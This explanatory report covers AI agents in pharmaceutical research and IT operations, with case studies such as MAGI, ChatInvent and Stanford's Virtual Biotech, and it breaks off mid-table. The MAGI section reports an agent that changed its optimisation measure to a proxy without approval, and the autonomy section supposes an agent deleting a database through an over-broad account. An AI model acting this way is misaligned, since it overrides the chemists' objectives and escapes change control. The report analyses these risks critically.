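# AI agents in drug research and IT operations: autonomy, oversight and accountability

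## What AI agents are and where drug companies use them

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal set by people, planning the steps and using other software or instruments to carry them out. Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Drug companies use agents in both research and IT operations. In research, agents search old study reports, propose molecules and, in some laboratories, run experiments. In IT operations, the work of keeping a company's computer systems running, they investigate faults and sometimes repair them. The two areas overlap. For example, chemists may rely on a database of test results that IT engineers maintain, and an agent working for either group can damage it.

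### The agent loop

*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents for chemistry, describes the LLM as a controller that interprets a goal, breaks it into actions, calls tools, takes in the results and revises the plan. A tool call is one request from the agent to another program or machine, such as a database query, a toxicity prediction or a server restart. The full sequence of plans, calls and results in one run is the agent's trajectory. Most earlier molecular AI models did one job, such as predicting a property of a molecule, and the chemist decided whether to believe the result and what to do next. An agent takes over some of those decisions.

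One example is PRINCE, the Preclinical Information Center, which the German drug company Bayer built with the software consultancy Thoughtworks. It answers questions from decades of preclinical safety reports, which cover the tests done before a drug reaches human trials. *Building Reliable Agentic AI Systems* (Kulkarni, 2026), a Thoughtworks consultant's account of the project, describes how PRINCE handles a question about whether a particular study recorded any of four known side effects, including ataxia (loss of coordination) and piloerection (hair standing on end). PRINCE first checks that the question is specific enough, and asks the user to clarify if it is not. A planning step then chooses the data sources. One model extracts search terms and builds a filter that limits the search to that study, while a smaller model rewrites the question in five other ways, so that the search also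 finds a report describing "unsteady movement". A separate agent then checks whether the evidence is complete. If there are gaps, the system retrieves more; if not, a writing agent drafts the answer for a person to review.

For a question this narrow, the steps are almost fixed, and a well-built search engine could carry out most of them. Planning matters more when one result determines the next step. If a user asks about a compound instead of a study, PRINCE might query a table to find the relevant studies, use the study numbers to search the full reports, and then check whether it has enough information to answer. As Bayer added data sources with overlapping contents, the model sometimes had trouble choosing the right one, and Kulkarni credits the separate planning step with a large improvement.

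The equivalent in IT is restarting a failed server. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI for running online services, use the case of a payment service whose new release keeps filling memory and never frees it. Payments slow down, the checkout page retries them, and the retries add traffic that makes everything slower. Three kinds of software would handle this differently:

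- A chatbot would explain to an engineer how to restart the service, and the engineer would do the rest.
- A script would restart the service whenever memory passed a limit. Response times would recover for a while, the memory would fill again, and the script would restart it again.
- An agent could fetch the memory readings, register that the restart had helped only briefly, look up recent changes, find the new release and propose a return to the previous version. It would then check that response times and the backlog of payments had gone back to normal.

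Zhao and colleagues count a system as agentic if it has at least two of four properties: an explicit operational goal, a record of the investigation that persists between steps, repeated choices about what to examine or which tool to use, and a decision to stop, escalate or act on new evidence. This is a fairly low standard, and a monitoring script with a stated goal and a sensible rule for when to alert an engineer nearly meets it. A supplier's count of its customers' agents may therefore include fairly simple software.

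### From target to manufacture

Drug work usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity a drug might usefully change. Chemists look for compounds that act on the target and improve the best of them through rounds of design, synthesis and testing. In preclinical studies, researchers test promising compounds in cells and animals to look for toxic effects and help set a safe starting dose. Clinical trials follow, normally in three phases. The first studies safety in a small group of people, the second looks for a dose and early signs of benefit in a larger group of patients, and the third is a large comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company legally responsible for a trial is its sponsor. If regulators approve the drug, the company manufactures it at scale and collects reports of side effects for as long as it stays on the market.

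GxP is the family of quality rules for this work, with the "x" standing for the activity. The early search for targets and molecules falls mostly outside these rules. They mainly start to apply with the preclinical safety studies that a company will submit to a regulator, which come under good laboratory practice (GLP). Good clinical practice (GCP) covers trials, good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers production, and a further set covers safety monitoring after approval. Whether the rules apply depends more on how the data will be used than on the building or machine it comes from, so one instrument can be used for an exploratory experiment and a regulated study on the same day.

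Companies already use AI on the regulated side of that line, often for clerical work. At the British company GSK, reports of possible side effects arrive by email, post and fax, and getting one to the right specialist can take hours. According to Mills (2026), GSK uses both AI and conventional automation to classify the reports, set priorities and route them. Specialists still make the medical decisions. Mills's Newsweek article, *Seeking Value*, is linked to a video series presented by Cognizant, a GSK contractor. PRINCE is also close to the line because it reads reports of finished safety studies and helps staff draft regulatory documents.

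### IT operations in a regulated company

An IT operations team looks after production systems, the live systems that staff, customers or patients depend on. It monitors them for signs of trouble. When something breaks, the team handles incident response, which means working out what failed and why, limiting the damage, restoring service and learning from the fault. It also installs changes, from security patches to new releases, and manages access rights, which determine who can read or alter what. Much of this work is routine. Saram Consulting's guide *The Life Sciences IT Agent Portfolio* (2026) lists support tickets, validation paperwork and quarterly access reviews among the work that uses up the budget of a 500-person biotech company.

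Vendors sell general-purpose products for such work. Fortune (2026) describes a range of agents from ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage IT requests. ServiceNow says these agents can triage a security incident without human intervention and leave a full audit trail, a secure, time-stamped record of each action and who or what took it.

A badly handled server restart can do more harm in a drug factory than in most industries, where it loses a company some money and goodwill. The factory's server may hold the temperature readings for a batch of vaccine, and the company cannot release the batch without proof that it is good. If the restart loses twenty minutes of readings, the company may not have that proof, even if the vaccine is good. Laboratory systems carry the same risk, because an update that changes how software rounds a measurement can turn a pass into a fail, or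 a fail into a pass.

GxP relies on two practices, validation and change control, that IT departments elsewhere follow more loosely. Validation is documented evidence that a system does what the company intends, and changing the system can put that evidence out of date. Change control means that someone proposes, assesses, approves and records a change before anyone makes it. An agent that repairs a fault in four minutes but skips those steps restores the service and leaves a system that nobody has assessed. Saram Consulting argues that agents need the same rigour as any other computerised system in a GxP setting. The firm has a commercial interest in this field, but it would be odd to lower the standard because an LLM made the change.

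### Autonomy, permission and accountability

An agent's nominal autonomy is what it is meant to do without asking a person. Its effective autonomy is what it could do with the credentials, tools and network access within its reach, including when a control fails. The two can differ widely. Suppose a company sets up an agent to read system logs and recommend repairs, and runs it under a senior engineer's account. The agent is meant only to give advice, but it could delete the database because the engineer's account can. A read-only account would reduce its effective autonomy, while a written instruction not to delete anything would not. Limiting access in this way follows the principle of least privilege, under which a user or an agent gets only the access that the task needs.

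People can supervise an agent in two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. The second arrangement works only if there is time to intervene or a way to undo the damage, so it depends heavily on reversibility, which is how completely and quickly someone can undo an action. Engineers can usually reinstall a release they have withdrawn, but they cannot recover a deleted file that has no backup, and a chemist cannot recover the last milligrams of a compound used up in an experiment.

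Li and colleagues grade chemistry agents by the largest feedback loop a system can complete without human intervention. Level 1 covers assistants and fixed workflows. At level 2 an agent revises its proposals using computation alone, at level 3 it uses the results of physical experiments, and at level 4 it sets its own research agenda. The levels are useful for comparing systems by demonstrated ability, but whether a company should let a level 3 system order reagents unsupervised is a separate question.

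Discussions of agents often conflate three questions: whether an agent can do a task, whether it is permitted to, and who is accountable for the result. Zhao and colleagues separate the first two by looking at what 22 LLM-based systems for IT operations did when their developers evaluated them, rather than what the developers hoped they would eventually do. Fourteen were copilots, which give advice for a human to judge and carry out. Six could investigate on their own but only read data. Two could change a live or simulated system, both within tight limits. One of those two was tested in a user study and the other in interactive test environments, and neither had been through a controlled comparison in production. A high score for diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that letting the agent perform the repair would make recovery faster or safer, and most of the experiments that could settle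 this have yet to be done.

Companies can give an agent partial permission to act on its own. *From Replacement to Orchestration* (Boussaid, Heemskerk and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "autonomy wallet" for agents in corporate research. Each agent gets a fixed allowance of computing, time and money, along with limits on the data it can reach, the riskiness of its experiments and the decisions it can take. When the allowance runs out, the agent can no longer act on its own and a person has to step in. The idea is appealing but has little evidence behind it so far. The proposal draws on four interviews. Three of the interviewees co-wrote the paper, and none of the four works for a drug company.

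Accountability does not follow from either of the other two. A sponsor answers to regulators for its trial whether staff, contractors or software did the work. Inside the company, responsibility is less clear. One team may have built the agent, a supplier trained the model, an engineer granted access and a manager approved the project, each assuming that someone else was checking the output. A capable agent can act within its permissions and still cause harm that nobody expected to be accountable for.

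### How far adoption had gone by late 2026

At least in laboratories, agents were common in pilots but rare in routine use. Cenevo (2026), which sells laboratory software, surveyed 113 life-science professionals in January 2026. It found that 27% were exploring or piloting agents and 5%, about six people, were using them in production. By comparison, 25% had some form of generative AI in full production. Nearly three quarters of respondents worked for drug or biotech companies, half of those for companies with more than 5,000 employees. The rest came from universities, contract research organisations and elsewhere. The sample is small, and Cenevo has a commercial interest in the subject. The field also changes quickly, so the share using agents in production had probably risen by December.

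Two other surveys covered AI in general. AZoLifeSciences' *New Pistoia Alliance Poll Finds Regulatory Teams Benefit Most from AI* (2026) reports a poll by the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit that promotes collaboration in life-science research, at a conference with 300 attendees. About 30% said their organisation had a company-wide AI platform, while 69% lacked clear measures of whether AI was cutting the cost or time of research. In December, The Biotech Times' *Beghou survey* (2026) gave results from the consultancy Beghou's survey of 180 biopharma leaders. It found that 94% expected a return on AI within a year, but only 58% measured returns and 10% reported gains at scale.

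Suppliers give much higher figures. IQVIA, which runs trials and sells data for the industry, claims that 19 of the top 20 drug companies use its agents, according to IntuitionLabs. Both this figure and Cenevo's 5% can be true, because a company with 50,000 staff counts as a user even if only one team uses agents. Broad use of the label "agentic" also inflates the numbers. *Agents in the Wild*, a conference tutorial by Yang, Venkit and colleagues (2026), cites a report of over 750 "agentic applications" at Moderna but does not say how many of these plan their own steps or call tools.

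Drug companies' own statements are more modest than the headlines. VentureBeat introduces Merck as cutting its drug discovery cycles by a third with agents, but later in the article reports that one AI-assisted cycle was 33% shorter. Executives also tend to talk about AI as a whole rather than agents specifically. BioSpace quotes Pam Cheng, AstraZeneca's head of global operations, on "measurable efficiencies" from AI across research and operations, which could come from agents or from other tools, such as forecasting models.

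Drug companies have said little publicly under their own names about agents in their IT operations, and most public accounts come from suppliers. Genpact's *How a pharmaceutical company transformed IT support with agentic AI* describes an automated support system for an unnamed global drug company. Cleanroom Technology's *Pharma sector uses AI agents to reduce IT incident response times* (2026) presents the view of an executive at KTSL, an IT supplier. In a sponsored article, ServiceNow says it helps AstraZeneca save more than 30,000 hours a year, but that figure doesn't show what any agent has permission to change.

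The nearest thing to a first-hand account also comes from AstraZeneca. Cambridge Service Alliance's *Balaji Ramalingam, Astra Zeneca* summarises how the company's internal business-services group, which supports finance, human resources, research and compliance, is building AI into its work. The group chooses between a human "in the loop", a human "over the loop" (apparently the same as on the loop) and full automation, based on the probability and severity of harm. One service lets staff question company data in ordinary language instead of reading fixed dashboards. This is internal digital support, which is related to IT operations but doesn't involve the autonomy of an agent allowed to restart a server.

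## Agents designing molecules from drug companies' project data

AstraZeneca has published more about its research agents than about its IT agents. In October 2026, its researchers and AMD Silo AI, an AI laboratory owned by the chipmaker AMD, released *From Benchmark to Bench* (Llompart, Guner and colleagues, 2026), a study of MAGI, an agent that designs molecules. The researchers tested MAGI on nine past projects from GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca. Most tests of chemistry agents check whether the agent can use its tools or solve generic exercises. These projects, by contrast, had real constraints, and the companies' chemists had already worked through them, so the researchers could compare the agent's proposals with the compounds that people went on to make.

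All nine projects were in lead optimization, the stage at which chemists turn a promising compound, or lead, into one fit for preclinical testing. A lead acts on the target but usually has faults, such as dissolving poorly or failing to cross the gut wall. Fixing one property often worsens another. For example, a greasier molecule may cross membranes more easily but hardly dissolve in water. Making and testing compounds is slow, so chemists also use scoring models, which predict a molecule's properties from its structure. A design agent depends on these models even more than a chemist does, because they are its main evidence that a proposed molecule is good until someone makes and tests it.

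### The target profile and the tools

MAGI works from a target profile, a machine-readable statement of what the project wants. For each property, the profile gives the scoring model to use, the value to reach and the weight the property carries. MAGI converts each prediction into a desirability between 0 and 1. It then raises each desirability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together and takes a root, which gives a weighted geometric mean. For a profile with $n$ properties, the overall score is:

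$$D = \left(d_1^{w_1} \times d_2^{w_2} \times \cdots \times d_n^{w_n}\right)^{1/(w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_n)}$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the molecule's desirabilities on the individual properties, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the properties' weights. Because the formula multiplies the desirabilities, a molecule that fails completely on one property scores zero overall. An ordinary average would give a molecule with desirabilities of 1 and 0 a score of 0.5. The profile also contains guardrails, which a molecule either passes or fails. In one GSK project, for instance, the molecular weight had to stay below 440.

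Every profile has a version number. The agent can change secondary objectives, weights and search settings, but only by saving a new version. The primary objective, the guardrails and the data cut-off stay the same throughout a campaign.

The language model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 24 tools for checking which services were available, fetching data, editing the profile, scoring molecules, running optimization jobs and collecting the results. It had no tool for running a laboratory instrument or ordering a compound. This puts MAGI at level 2 on Li and colleagues' scale for chemistry agents. Agents at that level revise their proposals using computation alone.

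MAGI can generate molecules in two ways:

- **Directly.** Claude proposes about five structures per round, written in SMILES, a notation that spells out a molecule as text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO.
- **Through REINVENT 4.** This is a molecule generator that AstraZeneca uses in-house. The agent turns the profile into a scoring function and picks a few starting molecules. REINVENT produces variants in batches, scores them and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring kinds more likely in the next batch. The agent then chooses about five from the resulting pool.

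Both routes use the same scoring models. If a scoring service fails, MAGI leaves the value blank and never fills it with the language model's own estimate. This is sensible because an invented number would look just like a real prediction in the ranking.

### Nine projects replayed

In each project the agent saw a starting compound and four related compounds with their measurements, while the researchers withheld the rest. The Sanofi projects also had cut-off dates. Of the 1,015 compounds in the project on factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting, the 803 from before 28 July 2004 could be used to train the scoring model, and the 212 later ones stayed hidden from both the model and the agent. The project on renin, a protein that helps control blood pressure, had only 147 compounds before its cut-off in February 2007 and 241 after it.

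Each campaign ran for five rounds. In each round, the agent received the project background and current objective, generated and scored molecules, and chose about five to carry forward. REINVENT's pools held about 29,000 to 205,000 records per project, from which the agent shortlisted 18 to 25 molecules.

Six of the nine campaigns met their primary objective, according to the scoring models. In the GSK projects, one qualifying molecule was enough. The results include LogD, which measures how strongly a compound prefers a fatty liquid to water, and each step of 1 is a tenfold difference. Potency is also on a logarithmic scale, where 8 means that the compound works at about 10 nanomolar and 9 at about 1 nanomolar. Solubility is in micromolar (µM), a unit of concentration.

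| Project | Primary objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GSK-S1 | Raise kinetic solubility fourfold, from 330 µM | Not met |
| GSK-S2 | Raise membrane permeability about 18-fold | Met through REINVENT only |
| GSK-S3 | Lower logD from 4.3 to 3.2 | Met by both routes |
| GSK-S4 | Lower logD from 5.7 to 2.85 | Met by both routes |
| AstraZeneca (undisclosed target) | Lower logD below 3.0 | Met |
| Sanofi, factor Xa | Potency of at least 8.5 | Met |
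| Sanofi, MMP-8 | Potency of at least 8.5 | Not met |
| Sanofi, PPARδ | Potency of at least 8.0 | Met |
| Sanofi, renin | Potency of at least 8.0 | Not met |

Using REINVENT took four to nine times as many operations as the direct route, because the agent had to launch jobs, monitor them, recover from failures and collect results. These counts leave out the scoring calls inside REINVENT's own loop, which would raise its total by roughly four orders of magnitude. But REINVENT searched more widely than Claude, which stayed closer to the compounds it had seen. Claude reached the objective more often on the Sanofi projects, but only REINVENT reached it on GSK-S2, so neither route was consistently better.

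Four chemists also took a blinded test of 28 questions. In twelve, they saw one of the agent's molecules beside a similar compound that the researchers had withheld, and tried to identify the agent's. None did better than chance. In another eleven, they chose which compound to test next and showed no preference for Claude's, REINVENT's or the company's. In the last five, they judged the agent's reasoning about how changes in structure affect a molecule's properties, and found it plausible but incomplete.

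The test is too small to show that the two kinds of molecule are indistinguishable. Four chemists answered twelve questions each, and if they got exactly half of the 48 right, their true success rate could still be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. The test is also fairly easy for the agent, because many of the withheld compounds turned out badly, so a molecule can look like one a chemist would make and still be a poor drug. In the GSK-S1 project, the least soluble withheld compound dissolved less than a hundredth as well as the best.

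### Why the scoring models decided the outcome

Llompart and colleagues conclude that success depended on the accuracy of the scoring models, not on how MAGI generated its molecules. The clearest case is GSK-S1, where the kinetic solubility model was trained on compounds that dissolved up to about 200 µM. The starting compound was at 330 µM and the goal was about 1,300 µM, so the model had to extrapolate for every promising molecule. Such models' predictions tend to fall within the range of their training data, so a molecule that actually met the goal could get a prediction well below it, whether it came from Claude or REINVENT. The goal was chemically possible, since GSK's best compound had measured almost exactly that value.

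The renin campaign failed for a related reason. Its model ranked the later compounds poorly, with a rank correlation of only about 0.31 between predicted and measured potency (1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship). The models for the other three Sanofi projects all scored above 0.4. By contrast, all three campaigns to lower logD succeeded, and the logD model was one of the best available. It explained about 74% of the variation in logD among compounds kept out of its training, compared with 48% for the kinetic solubility model.

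A better generator can't make up for a poor scoring model, and searching through more molecules may even make the selection worse. If the model's errors are partly random, several of the top five molecules out of 200,000 will be ones it has overrated, and a larger pool will contain more of these errors.

For its general property models, MAGI checks a molecule's similarity to the training data in two ways and flags the molecule as unfamiliar if it falls short on either. These checks measure only similarity, not the probability that a prediction is right. The Sanofi project models had no formal check of this kind. Instead, MAGI treats disagreement between three differently built models as a sign that a prediction may be unreliable.

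The conclusion is plausible, but nine campaigns are limited evidence for it, and two of them fit it poorly. The MMP-8 model ranked the later compounds about as well as the factor Xa and PPARδ models did, yet its campaign missed the target. GSK-S2 counts as a success even though its permeability model was the weakest of the seven general models, explaining only 41% of the variation. That model also predicted passage through a layer of cultured cells, whereas GSK had measured passage through an artificial membrane.

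The GSK-S2 result points to a deeper problem. The same models guided the search and were used to judge its results, and the researchers did not make or measure any of the proposed molecules. An inaccurate model can produce a false success as easily as a false failure, so "met" in the table means only that a predicted value passed a threshold. Boltz-2, a program that predicts how a molecule fits into a protein and how tightly it binds, gave different results from the project models for the later renin and PPARδ compounds. Adding its predictions to the ranking changed the top five substantially.

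The study also can't show how much the agent contributed. Each condition had only one run, with one language model, so luck may explain some of the differences. No control kept the objective fixed by running the same search for five rounds with version 1 of the profile, so nobody can tell whether the agent's revisions helped. Finally, the cut-offs kept later results out of the project models, but Claude may have learned about GSK's four series in training, since GSK published them in 2020 and 2021.

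### When the agent changed the measure

In the GSK-S1 campaign, the agent was supposed to improve kinetic solubility, the amount of a compound that stays dissolved when a chemist dilutes a concentrated solution into a watery buffer. When its proposals fell short, the agent adopted a proxy without being asked. It used thermodynamic solubility, which is the amount that dissolves from the solid once everything has settled. Its proposals then improved on the new measure but still missed the original goal, and Llompart and colleagues recorded the campaign as a failure.

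There is a good scientific case for the switch. The model for thermodynamic solubility explained 70% of the variation in its test compounds, and its training data extended far beyond the project's goal. The two properties are related, since both depend on a molecule's affinity for water. A chemist whose instrument could not read above 200 would look for another one, and colleagues would probably approve. Continuing to optimize against a model that could not show when a compound met the goal would have wasted the remaining rounds.

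It was also a change of objective, even though the agent followed its rules. The primary objective stayed in the profile, and the proxy was added as a secondary one. Suppose the two have equal weight and every candidate gets a desirability of 0.2 for kinetic solubility because the model can't distinguish between them. A candidate with 0.4 for thermodynamic solubility then scores 0.28 overall, and one with 0.8 scores 0.40. The proxy now determines the whole ranking, although kinetic solubility is still listed as the primary objective.

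How much this matters depends on how closely the two properties are correlated in this family of molecules, which nobody measured. A compound that forms very stable crystals, for example, may stay in solution during a quick dilution test but dissolve poorly as a powder. The improvement after the switch is weak evidence that the switch was right, because a search usually improves whatever it optimizes. An agent that can choose its own measures could also drift towards those that are easiest to improve, even without intending to mislead.

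MAGI already keeps much of the record needed for such a change. It saves every message, tool request, result and profile version, and attaches the version to each molecule's score, so a chemist can find out what changed and why. Llompart and colleagues count a revision as a scientific adaptation only if the transcript links it to earlier evidence, and they log repairs to failed tool calls separately.

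The chemist would also need to know what difference the change made. The simplest way to show this is to score each later shortlist under both the old profile and the new one, which takes little extra work because the scoring models are already running. It would also help to trace the consequences later. *El Agente Fármaco* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes a drug-design agent that stores its molecules and results in a shared database, along with how it obtained each one. If a proxy proved misleading, a team with such a database could find every molecule the agent had chosen because of it.

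In change-control terms, MAGI's agent proposed and recorded the change, but nobody else assessed or approved it. That is fine for a replay of old projects, where a bad decision wastes only computing time. In a live project, the shortlist goes to chemists who may spend weeks making the compounds, so the project's lead chemist should approve a new proxy before that work starts. If every small adjustment needed approval, people would soon stop reading the requests. A reasonable rule would let the agent adjust weights within an agreed range and require approval when it adds or replaces a property.

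The fixed primary objective was the most useful safeguard here. Because the agent could not redefine success, the final result still showed that the campaign had failed on kinetic solubility. Llompart and colleagues don't explain whether the software blocks changes to the fixed parts of a profile or the agent is just told not to make them. In a live project, the software would need to block them.

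### ChatInvent and the work of daily use

MAGI was an experiment, but AstraZeneca also has a design agent that its scientists can use in their work. *Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatInvent, a chat application that helps chemists design molecules and plan how to make them. A user might ask for molecules similar to the cancer drug Gleevec but with a lower logD. ChatInvent looks up the structure, uses REINVENT to generate variants, scores them and displays the results. Previously, the user needed to know how to run each program and prepare its files.

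The first version was a single agent that handled every tool and instruction. As the team added functions, it had to carry more and more text from step to step, which made it slower, more expensive and less reliable. The team replaced it with a supervisor agent that divides each request among specialist agents for design, synthesis, data analysis and preparatory tasks such as converting compound names to SMILES.

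He and colleagues list ten typical errors from development. The agent sometimes tried to solve a chemistry problem itself instead of calling a tool. It also altered file paths and made assumptions about what newly added tools needed. In one of the more worrying errors, the supervisor cut off long SMILES strings when passing them on. A shortened string can still describe a real molecule, so every later step can work correctly but on the wrong compound. For instance, if CCO loses its last letter, ethanol becomes ethane.

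Some errors disappeared when the team moved to a newer language model, and others required changes to how the agents passed messages. The team fixed many errors by making the instructions stricter, sometimes with capital letters or bold type. Stricter wording makes a mistake less likely but does not prevent it. The team fixed the problem of shortened strings more reliably by letting some specialists read the user's original request instead of the supervisor's copy.

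To catch new faults, the team wrote 33 test questions. It ran each one three times on both the old and new designs and checked their tool calls against a list of acceptable sequences. The multi-agent version was faster, used less text and fully completed more requests. But it made more errors when calling tools, though it often corrected them, and it chose a wrong sequence slightly more often. For the speed comparison, the team used mock tools that returned prepared answers, so delays in outside services would not distort the results.

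Tests like these can show that the agent called the right solubility model, but not whether the model's predictions were accurate. An agent could pass all 33 and still fail as MAGI did on GSK-S1. A company would therefore need to test its scoring models separately, on recent compounds from the projects where it plans to use them.

ChatInvent also took work to maintain. The team moved it from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then GPT-4o, and was preparing for GPT-5 when it wrote the paper. Each change took at least a week of rewriting prompts and retesting, because a prompt that worked with one model could produce quite different behaviour with the next. That is manageable for a research tool, but in GxP work a model change would also have to go through change control and might require new validation evidence, so a company would have good reason to upgrade less often.

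ChatInvent shows users in real time which tools the agent has chosen, what inputs it has sent them and in what order, so a specialist can spot a mistake. But the system is meant to give these tools to non-specialists, who are less likely to notice that a scoring model is outside its range. He and colleagues recognise that wider access brings this kind of risk, and they call for governance to prevent accidental misuse and ensure that people can validate and review the outputs. They give no figures on whether ChatInvent has made any project faster or better, so their paper is stronger evidence of what it takes to run such a system than of its benefits.

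### The Virtual Biotech: thousands of agents on public data

A Stanford University group has used agents at an earlier stage of drug research, when researchers decide which targets to pursue. *The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) came out as a preprint in February, and the journal *Science* published the work in September. The system draws on biomedical and clinical-trial data, while MAGI uses a company's measurements of its own compounds.

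The system is organised like a drug company. A "chief scientific officer" agent agrees the question with the user, delegates parts of it to specialist agents in fields such as genetics, disease biology and clinical data, and then combines their findings. According to Stanford's project website, *The Virtual Biotech*, a separate reviewer agent examines the methods and claims and can request more analysis if the evidence is incomplete.

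Zhang and colleagues used more than 37,000 "clinical-trialist" agents to turn clinical-trial records into structured data. Each agent handled a single trial, and the system produced its first finding in under a week, according to 爱范儿's *AI新药摸到返老还童门槛？* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Virtual Biotech* (2026) describes a company made up of 37,000 agents in various departments, but that figure reflects one job repeated in parallel, and the group of specialists behind the analysis was far smaller.

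The analysis covered 55,984 trials to find which features of drug targets were associated with success. The main finding was that drugs aimed at the products of genes active mostly in particular cell types were 40% more likely to move from phase I to phase II and 48% more likely to reach the market. These drugs also had a 32% lower rate of adverse events. A plausible explanation is that a drug whose target is absent from most tissues has fewer places to cause unwanted effects.

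These are associations in past trials, and a company that chose its targets this way might not see the same benefit. Cell-specific targets may be more common in some diseases than others, and success rates differ widely between diseases. The result also depends on the agents' work, because they both classified the trial outcomes and derived the measure of cell specificity. Random mistakes in classifying the trials would usually make a real association look weaker, but a systematic mistake, such as judging cancer trials more generously than others, could create a false one. People could check for this by classifying a random sample of the trials themselves and comparing the results. They could also test whether cell specificity predicts the outcomes of trials that finish after the analysis.

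The other two studies were narrower. In one, the agents assessed B7-H3, a protein found on many tumours, as a target in lung cancer. They proposed an antibody–drug conjugate, an antibody that carries a toxic drug to the cancer cell. The idea was sensible but not new, as companies including Daiichi Sankyo and Merck were already testing such drugs against B7-H3 in patients. In the other study, the agents looked into why a trial of the antibody vixarelimab in ulcerative colitis had ended early. They suggested that other signalling routes may have made up for the one the drug blocked, and proposed a biological marker for selecting patients in future trials.

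The reviewer agent is useful for catching weak methods and unsupported claims, but it is also an AI system and may make the same mistakes as the agents it checks. If it misreads a common phrase in trial records the same way they do, it will not catch the error. Stanford describes the outputs as hypotheses that need further testing and validation.

James Zou, one of the system's developers, also worked on the Virtual Lab, an earlier team of AI agents whose results were checked more thoroughly. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) reports that the Virtual Lab designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against variants of the COVID-19 virus. Researchers tested the designs in the laboratory, and two bound well to both the newer variants and the original virus. Testing a claim about success across 56,000 trials would take longer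 and could require years of new trials.

Stanford has released the Virtual Biotech's code, so outsiders can examine its methods. AstraZeneca's part of the MAGI study is harder to check. The company has kept the compounds, the target and the disease area confidential, so nobody outside the company can repeat that campaign.

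## An AI chemist that chose and ran its own experiments

In spring 2026, OpenAI and Molecule.one, a chemistry company based in Warsaw and San Francisco, connected the language model GPT-5.4 to a laboratory that could test its ideas with physical experiments, which neither MAGI nor the Virtual Biotech ran. Molecule.one supplied Maria, an agent system for chemistry, and the Maria Lab, where robots run reactions in volumes of about half a drop. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that the combined system found a way to raise the yield of a reaction that drug chemists use. The work took three months, from the first prompt on 4 March to sharing the results with outside experts on 4 June.

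### The reaction and the idea

Chan–Lam coupling uses a copper catalyst to join a carbon atom in one molecule to a nitrogen atom in another. Such bonds are common in medicines, and the reaction is convenient because the catalyst is cheap and the only other requirements are mild conditions and air. It works poorly on primary sulfonamides, a family of nitrogen compounds useful in making drugs. Their nitrogen is unreactive, and the other ingredient, a boronic acid, often breaks down before the two can join. Chemists can only test molecules they can make, so a low yield may lead them to abandon a promising compound.

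The copper changes form each time it joins two molecules, and an oxidant has to change it back before it can work again. Oxygen from the air usually does this, but oxidation can also destroy the boronic acid. GPT-5.4 proposed testing whether other oxidants could help restore the copper without destroying the acid. One of them was TEMPO, a mild, stable compound that chemists already use in other copper reactions.

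The model did not go straight to this idea. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* summarises its reasoning in three phases:

1. GPT-5.4 started with greener solvents, moved on to boric acid as an additive, and then settled on primary sulfonamides. It drew on a university study by Gandhi, Brown and colleagues (2025), who had run 3,904 reactions and found that the best conditions varied greatly from one sulfonamide to another.
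2. Chemists read the highest-ranked proposals and told the model to keep the same starting materials but explore different conditions. It drafted plans around copper salts, bases, oxidants and molecules that bind to copper. TEMPO appeared in several of them as "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter", but the last plan of this phase left it out.
3. Chemists asked the model to keep the structure of the plan and refine the details. During that work, GPT-5.4 put TEMPO back in.

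The model predicted that TEMPO would reveal something about how the reaction worked rather than improve the reaction. Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, makes the same point in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* (2026). He thinks the model would probably have dropped TEMPO if the laboratory could not have run as many experiments.

### What 10,080 reactions showed

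The laboratory ran two screens, each using the same number of reactants: 12 sulfonamides and 8 boronic acids, or 96 pairs. The first screen tested every pair in 53 mixtures (5,088 reactions) and compared ten oxidants. The second tested 52 mixtures (4,992 reactions) and varied the amounts of TEMPO and copper, along with other conditions. The results come from the preprint by Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*.

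| Screen | Measure | No added oxidant | With TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mean yield | 12.2% | 19.6% |
| First | Reactions above 30% yield | 9.9% | 26.6% |
| Second | Mean yield | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Second | Reactions above 30% yield | 15.6% | 37.5% |

In the first screen, TEMPO was the only oxidant that clearly raised the mean yield, and most of the others lowered it. That comparison used the best mixture for each oxidant at one copper level, so the base and solvent could also differ. The second screen isolated TEMPO's effect better because its control differed from the winning mixture only in lacking TEMPO. Adding TEMPO raised the number of pairs yielding more than 30% from 15 to 36 out of 96. This is a useful improvement, but the reaction still works poorly, with the other 60 pairs yielding 30% or less.

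As with MAGI's large pools of molecules, picking the best of 52 mixtures can favour lucky errors. Luck is an unlikely explanation here because the yield generally rose with the dose of TEMPO, and chemists saw the effect again when they ran 14 pairs by hand at a larger scale. TEMPO gave more product in 11 of the 14, and more than twice as much in eight. In the best case, the yield rose from 36% to 99%. In the other three, TEMPO made no difference or reduced the yield, in one case by about three quarters. Nine of the boronic acids in these tests had not been in either screen, so the effect isn't limited to the original set.

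The idea was not entirely new. Patrick Lam, one of the two chemists the reaction is named after, had tried TEMPO in his early work and found that it only occasionally worked better than oxygen. Chemists then largely ignored it for this purpose. Rzymkowski and colleagues believe theirs is the first report that TEMPO improves the coupling of primary sulfonamides. Four outside experts who reviewed the preprint for OpenAI supported that claim, but they did not repeat the experiments.

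### Where people intervened

| Step | AI and robots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Chose primary sulfonamides as the problem to work on | Chose the types of reaction and wrote the prompts |
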